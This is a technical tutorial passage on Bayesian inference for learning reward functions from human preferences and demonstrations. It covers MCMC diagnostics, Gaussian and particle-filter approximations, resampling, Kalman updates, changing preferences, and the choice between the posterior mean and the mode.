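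A chain can miss part of the belief and still look normal. In the example with two peaks, a chain stuck near one of them would show a steady average, a reasonable acceptance rate and a large effective sample size. The best protection is to run several chains from widely separated starting points and compare them. The usual statistic, R-hat, compares the spread of all the chains pooled with the spread within each one, and is close to 1 when they agree. Many users now want it below 1.01. If one chain stays near a clearance weight of 0.9 and another near −0.9, each with a spread of 0.1, R-hat is about 13. But if both chains start near the same peak, R-hat can be close to 1 even though they have missed the other peak.

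Plots of each weight against the step number show slow drifts that a single statistic can miss. With two or three weights, a grid gives a nearly exact answer to compare the samples against. Another check tests the whole calculation on simulated people. The tester draws weights from the prior, generates answers from the response model, runs the sampler, and counts how often the 90% intervals contain the true weights. Shen and colleagues did this for the weights divided by the temperature, and found coverage of 88.9% after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. Both figures are close to 90%, so the sampler worked correctly, at least for people who answer exactly as the model assumes.

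### Gaussian approximations and Gaussian processes

Instead of storing samples, one can fit a Gaussian to the posterior. The Laplace approximation puts its centre at the posterior's peak and takes its spread from how sharply the log posterior curves there. For the two-option softmax with β = 1 and a Gaussian prior of spread σ₀, Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, gives the covariance matrix as approximately

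[ I/σ₀² + p₁(1 − p₁) x₁x₁ᵀ + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ) xₙxₙᵀ ]⁻¹

Here, I is the identity matrix, xₜ is the feature difference ΔΦ in question t, and pₜ is the predicted probability of picking the first option. Each answer narrows the belief along the direction of xₜ, most when pₜ is one half and hardly at all when pₜ is close to 0 or 1.

A fitted Gaussian is compact and fast, and it often describes the belief well after many answers, but it can be a poor fit when there are few answers and the prior is uniform on the ball. After a single answer, the likelihood keeps rising in the direction of the chosen option, so the belief peaks at the edge of the ball. A Gaussian centred there would put about half its probability on weights that the prior rules out. Samples can represent a belief that is lopsided and drops abruptly to zero at the edge of the ball.

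Laplace's method is one of a wider family of methods that replace the posterior with the closest member of some simple class. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) trains a language-model reward model to output such an approximation directly. Given some example choices, the model returns a distribution over the probability that one response is better than another, without sampling weights. This is fast, but *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports trying a variational method of this kind and finding its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing what to ask.

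A Gaussian process drops the weights and puts a probability distribution on the reward function itself, so the reward need not be linear in the features. For any finite set of trajectories, the prior over their rewards is jointly Gaussian, and trajectories with similar features have strongly correlated rewards. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot playing mini-golf with eight targets. To express any possible ranking of the targets, a linear reward would need several features, such as the distance to every target, whereas a Gaussian process needs only the speed and angle of the shot.

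This flexibility has drawbacks. Preference answers make the posterior non-Gaussian here too, so Bıyık and colleagues use the Laplace approximation. Their matrices grow by two rows with every comparison, and the authors assume a small number of features to keep the computation manageable. Choosing questions also takes more computation, because a Gaussian process requires many new draws for each trajectory considered, whereas with linear rewards one sampled w gives the reward of every trajectory through a dot product.

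### Why demonstrations are harder to sample from

The denominator in the softmax probability of an answer is a short sum, with one term for each option on the screen. A demonstration ξ, however, is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have taken, so its probability is exp(βR(ξ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) is the integral of exp(βR) over all those trajectories. This is a second intractable integral, inside the likelihood. Metropolis-Hastings doesn't remove it, because Z depends on w and the factor Z(w)/Z(w′) therefore remains in the acceptance ratio.

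Some methods leave Z out anyway. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) builds a prior from demonstrations and then refines it with preference questions. Its formula for the prior is just the exponential of β times the summed rewards of the demonstrations.

Leaving out Z can mislead the robot, for example in an empty room. With nobody around, clearance is 1 whatever the robot does, while speed can be anything from 0 to 1. The person demonstrates a fast trip, with totals of (1, 1). Without Z, the likelihood is exp(β(w₁ + w₂)), which is highest for the arrow at 45 degrees, so the robot concludes that the person values clearance as much as speed. But every possible trip had the same clearance, so the demonstration contains no information about w₂. With Z included, exp(βw₂) appears in both the numerator and the denominator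 and cancels.

In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey compare ways of handling the normalizer Z. Leaving Z out is harmless if it is the same for all w. For weights of length 1, this happens when the possible feature totals form a sphere centred at zero, but they note that real features rarely do. One can also estimate Z from randomly drawn trajectories, or replace it with its largest term, which comes from the best possible trajectory. The largest term dominates when people are nearly perfect, so using it alone works well for high β, while random trajectories work better for low β.

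They favour a fourth method, double Metropolis-Hastings, which makes Z cancel. After proposing w′, the algorithm runs a second, inner chain over trajectories to produce a fake demonstration ξ′, of the kind a person with weights w′ would give. For one real demonstration ξ, the acceptance ratio is then

r = [p(w′) × P(ξ | w′) × P(ξ′ | w)] / [p(w) × P(ξ | w) × P(ξ′ | w′)]

Z(w) and Z(w′) now each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel exactly. The fake demonstration works as a control, because a candidate w′ that assigns high reward to everything raises the ratio through the real demonstration but lowers it by as much through the fake one. The inner chain still has to run long enough for ξ′ to be a fair draw from the distribution over demonstrations given w′.

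In three simulated robot tasks, 100 simulated people who followed the assumed model exactly gave three demonstrations each. Double Metropolis-Hastings had the lowest average error in the estimated weights, and leaving Z out had the highest. When ten real people corrected a robot arm by hand, double Metropolis-Hastings again had lower error than the alternatives when the model allowed each correction to build on the previous one. In one small test, it took 20% longer than the simpler approximations for the same number of steps.

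### Sampling the last layer of a neural network

Bayesian learning from demonstrations requires further computation when the likelihood depends on the best achievable reward from each state, as in Ramachandran and Amir's version, because the machine must solve a planning problem for every proposed w. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) estimate that a single sample for an Atari video game takes more than 10 hours of training on a graphics processor. Their alternative, Bayesian REX, also starts from demonstrations but uses only their ranking. Its likelihood is the ordinary two-option softmax, which needs no planning.

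The reward is a neural network that scores the game screen. Brown and colleagues first train the whole network on the rankings and on side tasks, such as predicting the next screen or working out which action the player took. Then they freeze everything except the last layer. The frozen part turns each screen into 64 features, and the last layer holds their 64 weights, w. The reward is again w·Φ(ξ), so the computer can calculate each demonstration's feature totals once and store them. With 12 demonstrations, scoring a proposed w takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications and no further passes through the network. Drawing 100,000 samples from 66 comparisons took about five minutes on a laptop.

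For the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues ran chains of 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth, which left 9,750 samples. That count can overstate how many independent samples the chain provides. The chain moves on the surface of a 64-dimensional sphere, with a default step of 0.005 per weight. If the rankings contained no information and the chain accepted every proposal, 200,000 steps would estimate the average of a weight only about as accurately as 80 independent samples. Informative rankings confine the chain to a smaller region, which it can cross sooner, so the true number may be much higher. Brown and colleagues list rapid mixing of the chain among the assumptions behind their safety bounds.

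The samples can be used to estimate a game-playing policy's return under each plausible reward, which can reveal risks that the average hides. In the game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had a true score of zero but the highest average predicted return, 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four policies that played. The do-nothing policy survived until the emulator timed out, apparently collecting a small learned reward at every step. But in the worst 5% of the samples, its predicted return was −1,557 or lower, while the best playing policy's was 31.5 or lower.

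A good policy can have a bad lower tail. In Breakout, a policy that scored 401 points had a 5th-percentile value of −370, while one that never released the ball had a value of 1.0. The demonstrations had scored at most 32, so the rankings didn't show whether such unfamiliar play was good. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked run of each policy and sampled again, the first policy's value rose to 289 and the second's fell to −13.5.

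Sampling only the last layer leaves out uncertainty about the features. If the frozen part of the network doesn't represent something the person cares about, no sample will include it. The method also does poorly with few rankings. On small grid worlds, its policies fell short of the best possible return by 1.78 on average when it learned from two ranked demonstrations, compared with 0.04 for standard Bayesian learning from two optimal demonstrations. With 20 demonstrations each, the shortfalls were 0.006 and 0.009, respectively.

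*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* later compared last-layer sampling by NUTS with its own Gaussian belief. Over 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, the two predicted preferences about equally well, but a run took 780 minutes with NUTS and 12 with the Gaussian. NUTS had to process all the earlier answers again after each new one, while the Gaussian update used only the latest. A Laplace approximation over the whole network, which is also Gaussian, took 355 minutes and predicted much worse, so using a Gaussian does not guarantee speed or accuracy. None of the methods did well on labels from many people with differing preferences, where a belief may need several peaks. For such data, the paper suggests particle filters, which again store the belief as a set of samples but would probably be slower.

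## Updating the samples after each answer

Answers arrive one at a time, and the robot usually needs an up-to-date belief before it chooses the next question. Each posterior serves as the prior for the next answer, so if pₙ(w) is the belief after n answers, then

pₙ(w) ∝ P(qₙ | Qₙ, w) × pₙ₋₁(w)

The order of the answers doesn't matter as long as they are independent given w, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. If the person answers the two-room question once with B (the detour) and once with A (the dash), the five arrows end up with probabilities of 0.125, 0.226, 0.298, 0.226 and 0.125, whichever answer came first. This remains true when the robot uses earlier answers to pick each question, because its choice depends on w only through those answers and so adds no new factor containing w.

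### Drawing again or reweighting

One way to update the samples is to discard them and run a new Metropolis-Hastings chain on the full posterior. Biyik and colleagues do this after every answer when their system asks questions one by one. Sampling errors from one round don't carry over into the next, but every step of the chain has to compute the likelihood of every answer so far. Running a 20,000-step chain after each of 60 answers requires 20,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 60) = 36.6 million likelihood computations. This is fast when each likelihood needs only a short dot product, but slow when it requires running a neural network or a planner.

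The person also has to wait while new questions are produced. In four simulated tasks, Biyik and colleagues took 36 to 146 seconds per question when producing them one at a time, and about 3 seconds per question in batches of ten. Batches need new samples only once every ten answers. Sampling probably explains only part of the gap, because the one-at-a-time version also searched a continuous space of trajectories, while the batch version picked from a ready-made list.

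The alternative is to keep the old samples and change how much each one counts. Every sample w⁽ⁱ⁾ carries an importance weight vᵢ, which is a probability attached to the whole sample and has nothing to do with the reward weights inside it. After an answer q to question Q, the robot computes

vᵢ ← vᵢ × P(q | Q, w⁽ⁱ⁾)

for every sample and then divides all the vᵢ by their sum. Averages over the belief become weighted averages, v₁g(w⁽¹⁾) + … + v_M g(w⁽ᴹ⁾). Algorithms that work this way are called particle filters, and *particle* is another word for a sample. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) uses one to estimate preference parameters. With 1,000 samples and 60 answers, reweighting takes 60,000 likelihoods, about a six-hundredth of the figure for the repeated chains, and the robot can forget each answer once it has used it.

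### The example, answer by answer

The five arrows start with importance weights of 0.2 each. After the person answers B to the two-room question, with β = 1, the weights equal the posterior probabilities in the Metropolis-Hastings example. For instance, the new weight of the arrow at 90 degrees is 0.2 × 0.881 / 0.5 = 0.352, where 0.5 is the sum of the five products of old weight and likelihood. The belief's mean moves from (0.603, 0.603) to (0.397, 0.809), towards clearance.

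Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, much as correlation between the steps of a chain does. The usual estimate is

1 / (v₁² + v₂² + … + v_M²)

This equals M when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. After one answer it is 3.76. The table shows what happens if the person keeps answering B to the same question.

| Answers "B" | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° | Mean | Effective sample size |
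|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | (0.603, 0.603) | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.200 | 0.299 | 0.352 | (0.397, 0.809) | 3.76 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.150 | 0.336 | 0.467 | (0.279, 0.898) | 2.82 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.292 | 0.667 | (0.141, 0.965) | 1.88 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.161 | 0.836 | (0.064, 0.987) | 1.38 |

Some of this concentration is justified, since ten identical answers are good evidence that the person cares more about clearance. But the set can no longer represent the remaining uncertainty. A person at 80 degrees is still quite plausible, but the set has no arrow there, and reweighting can never create one. The set also has no arrow at 135 degrees, which would represent a person who would like the robot to go slowly for its own sake. Such a person would give ten B answers in a row with probability 0.56, compared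 with 0.28 for a person at 90 degrees.

This loss of useful samples is called degeneracy. Starting with more samples delays it, but the number required grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose the answers narrow the belief to a tenth of its original width along each of four features. The belief then fills one ten-thousandth of its original volume, and 1,000 samples from the prior would probably include none in that region.

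### Resampling and moving

Resampling replaces the weighted samples with equally weighted ones. In the simplest version, the robot draws M samples from the old set with replacement, picking each one with probability equal to its importance weight. Improbable samples tend to disappear and probable ones tend to appear several times, so later computation is concentrated on the more probable candidates.

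The draw adds noise. After ten B answers, all five draws land on the 90-degree arrow 41% of the time, which drops the 67.5-degree arrow despite its 16% probability. Systematic resampling reduces this noise by laying the weights end to end along a line and picking samples at evenly spaced points, all shifted by one random offset. In the example, it leaves only the 90-degree arrow 18% of the time. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024), which updates beliefs about how people rank items, offers systematic resampling and two other low-noise schemes alongside the simple draw.

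Chopin (2002) stresses in *A sequential particle filter method for static models* that none of these schemes cures degeneracy. Suppose resampling leaves four copies of the 90-degree arrow and one of the 67.5-degree arrow. Each has a weight of 0.2, so the formula for the effective sample size gives 5 again, although only two distinct candidates remain. Chopin merges identical copies before computing it. The merged weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which give an effective sample size of 1.47.

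To turn the copies back into distinct candidates, the robot has to move them. Particle filters for tracking vehicles get this almost for free, because the vehicle moves and the filter scatters its samples to allow for that. A fixed w doesn't move, so copies stay copies unless the algorithm does something extra. Chopin builds on a method by Gilks and Berzuini and repeats these steps, a procedure now known as sequential Monte Carlo for fixed parameters:

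1. Multiply the importance weights by the likelihood of the new answer.
2. If the weights have become too uneven, resample. A common threshold is an effective sample size below M/2, which the example reaches at the third answer.
3. After resampling, give every copy a Metropolis-Hastings step aimed at the current posterior.
4. Wait for the next answer.

Suppose the arrows represent a flat prior over all directions from 0 to 90 degrees. If the proposed move for one of the copies at 90 degrees is to 80 degrees, where ten B answers are 0.59 times as likely, the copy moves with probability 0.59 and otherwise stays. The copies need no burn-in because they already approximate the posterior, which the step leaves unchanged.

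Each move requires the likelihood of every past answer at the proposed w, so the robot must store the answers. Chopin proves that, under regularity conditions and with many observations, the precision lost by reweighting depends only on the ratio of new data to old. The robot can therefore wait longer between moves as answers accumulate. Moving the samples after 10, 20, 40 and 80 answers takes 150 likelihood evaluations per sample, compared with 3,240 for moving them after every one of the 80 answers.

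The size of the moves also matters. Tiny steps are usually accepted but leave the copies bunched together, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show that the copies have spread out. Chopin instead draws proposals from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the current weighted samples, regardless of the copy's current position, and applies Hastings's correction to the acceptance ratio. These proposals work well when the posterior is close to Gaussian, as it tends to be after many observations.

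Chopin tested the algorithm on 1,000 simulated yes-or-no observations from a probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with a similar one derived from the Gaussian. With five unknown weights and 2,000 samples, the estimated means typically varied by less than 0.003 between runs, and each run took about a minute on a desktop computer of the time. The estimates differed from the true weights by up to 0.07, almost entirely because there were only 1,000 observations, so drawing more samples would not have reduced the error much.

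A session with a person rarely reaches 1,000 answers. In the first few dozen, each answer can change the belief a lot, so the robot has to resample and move the samples often. Chopin warns that samples drawn from a flat prior may degenerate badly at this stage, and recommends starting with samples from a posterior that already includes some observations. The order of the data can also affect the samples, though not the exact posterior. The remedy is to shuffle the data first, but the robot can't do this while the person is still answering.

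For a linear reward with a few features, running a new chain after each answer is simple and hard to improve on. Reweighting is more attractive when each candidate w takes a lot of computation to evaluate, as it does under the regret model. Because reweighting keeps the same samples, the robot can store the planning solution for each one and reuse it for later answers. It has to plan again only when it moves the samples.

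Other methods separate the copies with less computation, but they distort the belief. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) reweights its samples of a user's preferences after each answer, fits a Gaussian to them, and draws a new set from that Gaussian. This avoids revisiting old answers, but every update removes any lopsidedness in the belief. In the example, where all the arrows have length 1, draws from the Gaussian would have many different lengths. Adding a little random noise to each copy also separates them, but it widens the belief every time unless the algorithm also pulls the samples towards their mean.

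### A Kalman filter instead of samples

If a Gaussian describes the belief well enough, the robot can store only its mean μ and covariance Σ and update both by formula. The Kalman filter does this when measurements depend linearly on the unknowns. The extended Kalman filter also handles nonlinear measurements, by approximating them as linear near the current mean. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* applies the extended Kalman filter to a neural-network reward with thousands of parameters θ.

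A covariance matrix for all of θ would be too large to handle easily, so the filter tracks the parameters only along the 200 main directions in which they moved during 420 steps of initial training on eight answers. It restricts the network's parameters to θ = Az + θ\*, where θ\* is their value at the end of that training, the columns of A are the directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers. The belief is a Gaussian over z.

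For each answer, the filter computes p̂, the predicted probability of A at the current mean, and a slope vector h, which is p̂(1 − p̂) times the gradient of the reward difference between the options. With y = 1 for answer A and y = 0 for answer B, the update is

K = Σh / (h·Σh + V)

μ ← μ + K(y − p̂)

Σ ← Σ − (h·Σh + V) KKᵀ

V is the assumed variance of the noise in the answer. A surprising answer makes y − p̂ large and moves the mean further. K concentrates the change in the parameters that are still uncertain and that affect the answer to this question.

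The same formulas work for the five arrows, with ΔΦ as the gradient. If we use a Gaussian with the arrows' mean and covariance, p̂ is one half at the mean, so we set V to 0.25, the variance of a coin toss. One answer B then moves the mean to (0.432, 0.773), slightly short of the exact (0.397, 0.809). With V = 0.07, the constant the paper uses for its networks, the mean overshoots to (0.278, 0.927). A variance of 0.07 fits answers with an error rate of about 8%, which is reasonable for the paper's simulated people, who made mistakes 5% to 15% of the time. But a constant V gives near-ties too much weight. The paper reports that its results were sensitive to the noise settings. With a small V and a wide initial belief, predictions improved for a few questions and then got steadily worse.

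The main comparison on the paper's control tasks scored each method by how well it predicted held-out answers over the whole session. The filter was 0.01 ahead of NUTS sampling of the last layer, which is not a clear difference (p = 0.064), and 0.05 ahead of an ensemble of five separately trained networks (p < 0.001).

The simulated people followed the softmax model with β = 7, so these scores don't measure how well the filter works when people answer differently. The choice of method affected behaviour less than prediction. Control policies trained on the learned rewards performed similarly across methods, and about as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward.

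### When the person's values change

So far we have assumed that w stays fixed. Suppose the person answers the two-room question with B ten times, then starts to value speed more and answers A ten times. The ordinary update multiplies all twenty likelihoods, so the robot assigns a probability of 0.89 to the arrow at 45 degrees. That arrow represents valuing speed and clearance equally, which the person may never have done.

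One remedy is to discount old answers. The robot picks a number γ between 0 and 1 and raises the old belief to that power before each update:

pₙ(w) ∝ P(qₙ | Qₙ, w) × pₙ₋₁(w)^γ × p₀(w)^(1−γ)

The last factor keeps the original prior, p₀, from fading along with the answers. An answer k questions old then counts as γᵏ of an answer. With γ = 0.8, the ten B answers followed by ten A answers put 91% of the probability on the two arrows that favour speed. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) uses the same kind of exponential discount to train language models on preferences collected over a long period, although it looks for a single best fit instead of a belief. The paper limits the total change in the reward but doesn't assume a particular path, so the change can be sudden.

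Discounting makes the belief less precise if the person's values are steady. With γ = 0.8, the answers together never count as more than 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 answers. After a hundred answers of B, the belief is the same as it was after five answers in the table, with a third of the probability away from 90 degrees. A γ closer to 1 makes the belief more precise but slower to react to change. The right value depends on how fast the person's values change, which a few answers can't show, because a run of surprising answers may come from a change of mind or just from mistakes.

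Another option is to model the change. Before each reweighting, the robot shifts every sample by a small random amount, which widens the belief to allow for drift and separates any copies. Similarly, the subspace filter adds 0.0001 to the variance in every direction after each answer, mainly to prevent overfitting. Over 60 answers, this allows for a drift of about 0.08 (one standard deviation) in each direction, compared with an initial spread of 0.26. When the added variance was much larger, the network didn't learn at all.

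Some changes in preference are temporary. A person in a hurry may want a faster robot today and a more careful one tomorrow, and discounting old answers would discard some that are about to become relevant again. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) models such a person as switching between moods, each with its own reward function. It learns both the rewards and the transitions between moods, and tests this in simulated driving. Inference is harder because the mood is hidden, so the likelihood of an answer has to average over the possible moods. For models with a hidden changing state, *SMC2* extends Chopin's algorithm by running a second particle filter inside the first to estimate the likelihood.

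Tests on changing preferences have mostly used simulated users. In *PREFER* (2026), which tailors summaries of product reviews, a simulated user's interest gradually shifts from one product aspect to another. Both versions of the system follow the shift with a lag, but the version that selects review evidence partly at random recovers better. This suggests that a system needs to keep showing people things that don't match its current estimate of their preferences in order to detect a change.

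*PEARL* (2026) studies a population in which only some users' preferences change, and tries to forget selectively. In one test, the preferences of 75% of the users changed rapidly over the first three rounds of training and then stayed the same. All the methods got worse during the change. By the tenth round, *PEARL* led a greedy method by 3.6 points because of what it had learned by exploring in the early rounds. The paper didn't test preferences that drift forever, on the grounds that real ones settle down. That seems plausible for many tastes, but we don't know from this test how the method would do with someone whose preferences don't settle.

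### Language models and the exact update

Language models also have to work out what a user wants from a series of choices, usually without any explicit belief. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared their updating with an exact Bayesian calculation. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which one the user preferred. Each flight had a departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user's weight on each feature was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives 624 possible users, excluding the one with zero weight on every feature.

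The comparison program, the Bayesian Assistant, had so few candidates that it could give each one a probability and update every probability after each choice. It needed no sampling, and degeneracy was not a problem because the list contained every possible user. After each round, Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy on 100 new sets of flights, where random guessing would score 33%.

| Who recommended the flights | After round 1 | After round 5 |
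|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the untrained models improved little after the first round, even when they were asked to reason step by step or given 30 rounds. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* says that models without the special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so their scores are a poor guide to how current systems would do without the training.

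Gemma learned more from training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, many of which were wrong, than from training on the correct answers. The Assistant's guesses show what to recommend given the evidence so far, while a correct answer in the first round reflects information that nobody could have had yet. The skill also transferred to other tasks. On hotel recommendations, which were not part of the training, Gemma scored 37% before this training, 53% after training on correct answers and 66% after training on the Assistant's guesses.

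In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that the version of Gemma trained on the Assistant's guesses made the same recommendation as the Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either version, as the product rule requires. The researchers could also read an approximation of the exact posterior from the networks' middle layers, and this approximation was more accurate in the version trained on the Assistant's guesses.

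Qiu and colleagues then recruited 500 people, who stated their preferences and chose among real sets of options. Every system's accuracy fell, including the Bayesian Assistant's, because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences. The language models trained on the Assistant's guesses now did better than the Assistant. Its arithmetic was still exact, but it judged each candidate set of preferences by its compatibility with the choices, which were sometimes inconsistent.

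## Using the mean of the belief as the estimate

A robot can't follow a thousand sampled reward functions at once, so it needs a single set of weights. The usual choice is the average of the samples. For example, the code in APReL's documentation prints the belief's mean as the "Estimated user parameters".

One argument for the mean is statistical. Write m for the mean of the belief and ŵ for any estimate. Then

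E‖w − ŵ‖² = E‖w − m‖² + ‖m − ŵ‖²

The first term on the right is the same for every estimate, and the second is zero only if ŵ = m, so the mean has the smallest expected squared error. Ramachandran and Amir cite this result and add that the median is best for absolute error. After one answer of B in the five-arrow example, the mean is (0.397, 0.809) and its expected squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.38 for the most probable arrow, at 90 degrees.

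The better argument for the mean is about the robot's behaviour, because that is what a person with a robot in the house cares about. Small errors in the weights can be harmless or serious, depending on how they affect what the robot does.

### The best behaviour on average

The feature totals of a given trajectory are fixed numbers, so if the reward is linear in w,

E[w·Φ(ξ)] = E[w]·Φ(ξ)

A trajectory's expected reward under the belief equals its reward under the mean weights. The trajectory that is best for the mean therefore has the highest expected reward, so the robot has to plan only once, no matter how many samples it has.

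Suppose the household robot can cross the room in four ways. The table uses the belief after the person has given one answer, B. The last column gives each trip's average reward over the least favourable 10% of the belief.

| Trip | Speed, clearance | Best for the arrows at | Expected reward | Average in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash | 1, 0 | 0° and 22.5° | 0.397 | 0.00 |
| Brisk trip | 0.6, 0.8 | 45° | 0.885 | 0.70 |
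| Slow trip | 0.45, 0.9 | 67.5° | 0.906 | 0.61 |
| Detour | 0, 1 | 90° | 0.809 | 0.20 |

A robot that uses the mean as its estimate selects the slow trip. A robot that knew w would average 0.991, which is 0.085 more than the slow trip averages, and the other three fall short by more.

Ramachandran and Amir prove a version of this for policies, whose results can depend on chance. They define a policy's loss as the value of the best policy for the true reward minus the value of the policy the robot follows. The best policy's value doesn't depend on the robot's choice, so minimising expected loss means maximising expected value, and the best policy for the mean reward maximises expected value in every state. They also state the theorem for other ways of combining the losses from different starting states, such as taking the largest, but their proof doesn't support this extension because the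 expected largest loss also depends on whether the losses occur together.

The argument for following the mean needs five premises:

1. The reward is linear in the parameters that the robot averages.
2. The samples measure reward on a common scale.
3. The robot should maximise expected reward, with no extra weight on bad cases.
4. The robot's choice now doesn't affect what it can learn later.
5. The belief gives each candidate the probability that the evidence justifies.

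### Parameters that should not be averaged

Suppose a robot must pass a pillar in the middle of a corridor. The person wants it to pass either one metre to the left of the pillar's centre or one metre to the right, and each has probability one half under the belief. Let θ be the preferred position, −1 or +1, and let the reward for passing at position x be exp(−(x − θ)²/0.18), a bell curve equal to 1 at the preferred position and almost zero a metre away.

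The mean of θ is 0, where the pillar stands. The expected reward there is 0.004, compared with 0.5 on either side. Averaging θ was a mistake because the reward isn't linear in θ. The robot should instead compute the reward of each possible path under every sample and average those rewards.

Different features would also solve the problem. If they record whether the robot passes on the left, passes on the right or hits the pillar, the two candidates might have weights of (1, 0, −5) and (0, 1, −5). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5, −5), so the robot is indifferent between the two sides and avoids the pillar.

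*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) includes an experiment in which the unknown parameter is a position. A simulated robot arm has to learn where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the reward is minus the distance from the spoon to the right place. If a belief put 70% on one spot and 30% on another 10 cm away, the mean would be 3 cm from the first spot. Holding the spoon at the mean would miss the right place by 4.2 cm on average, compared with 3 cm for holding it at the first spot.

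Neural networks have the same problem, since averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't generally average their outputs. Bayesian REX avoids it by sampling only the weights of the last layer, in which the reward is linear.

### Samples of unequal length

Suppose the belief consists of four equally weighted samples, one at (0.9, 0) and three at (0, 0.2). Three of the four represent a person who cares only about clearance, yet the mean is (0.225, 0.15), which favours speed. If the robot first rescales every sample to length 1, the mean is (0.25, 0.75), which favours clearance.

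The right average depends on what a sample's length represents. If length represents how consistently the person answers, it is no reason to give a longer sample more influence over what the robot does. But if it represents how much the outcome matters to the person, a longer sample should count for more, because more is at stake if that sample is correct. We can't tell from the person's answers which of the two length represents.

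Rescaling is the simplest remedy, and Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) use it in a robot-arm experiment, described below, in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. The result still depends on the units chosen for the features, because those units affect each candidate's length. If clearance ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, its weight would be a tenth as large in every candidate, and rescaling would then give the candidates different relative influence on the mean.

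### The length of the mean and the alignment score

When all the samples have length 1, the length of their mean shows how closely they agree. Samples that point in different directions partly cancel, so the mean is shorter than 1. In the example, its length is 0.90 after one answer of B, 0.98 after five and 0.99 after ten. The direction of the mean, which is 63.9 degrees after one answer, is the estimate of what the person values.

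If the true weights lie at 67.5 degrees, the estimate is off by less than 4 degrees, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.998. Papers on preference learning often report a different number, called the alignment score, which averages the cosine over the samples:

alignment = (1/M) × [cos(w\*, w⁽¹⁾) + … + cos(w\*, w⁽ᴹ⁾)]

Here w\* is the true weight vector, and cos(w\*, w⁽ⁱ⁾) is the cosine of the angle between it and sample i. Bıyık and colleagues computed the score from 100 Metropolis-Hastings samples in their work on easy questions, using a measure from Sadigh and colleagues. The samples in the example have importance weights, and the weighted average is 0.90.

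The two numbers differ because the alignment score also depends on how spread out the samples are. For samples of length 1, it equals the length of the mean times the cosine between the mean and w\*, which here is 0.90 × 0.998. A belief concentrated tightly around a direction 26 degrees from w\* would also score 0.90, but a robot would do worse acting on the mean of that belief than on the mean here, because it is much further from w\*.

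Including the spread does have the advantage that a lucky guess doesn't get a perfect score. Before the first answer, the mean of the five arrows points at 45 degrees. If that happened to be the person's true direction, the mean's cosine would be 1 but the alignment would be only 0.85. A paper that reports "alignment" should include a definition, since the word could refer to either number.

Nobody knows a real person's w\*, so nobody can compute either number. The robot can instead compute the average cosine between two independent samples from its belief, which equals the squared length of the mean, or 0.81 in the example. This is the alignment the robot should expect if its belief is sound.

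### The most probable value

The main alternative to the mean as a single estimate is the mode, the most probable value of w, also called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim argue that the mode is better because the mean averages over every possible reward, including infinitely many that conflict with what the expert did.

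They illustrate this with five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the expert always tries to move right. The learner knows the three middle rewards and has to infer the two at the ends. A robot that follows the posterior mean stays in the leftmost state once it is there, whereas one that follows the mode always tries to move right, as the expert does.

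The example favours the mode, which makes it weaker evidence against the mean. Choi and Kim centred Gaussian priors on the true values, 0.1 and 1, but restricted both rewards to the range from 0 to 1. Cutting off the tails left the peaks at the true values but moved the means to about 0.47 and 0.54, which gave the mode an advantage. With uniform priors, the mean got two states wrong and the mode again got none wrong. But the uniform case also suits the mode, because the expert's behaviour favours a low reward on the left and a high one on the right, which is close to the truth. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem guarantees that the mean gives the best average result over the belief, but the mean can still give a bad result for one particular truth.

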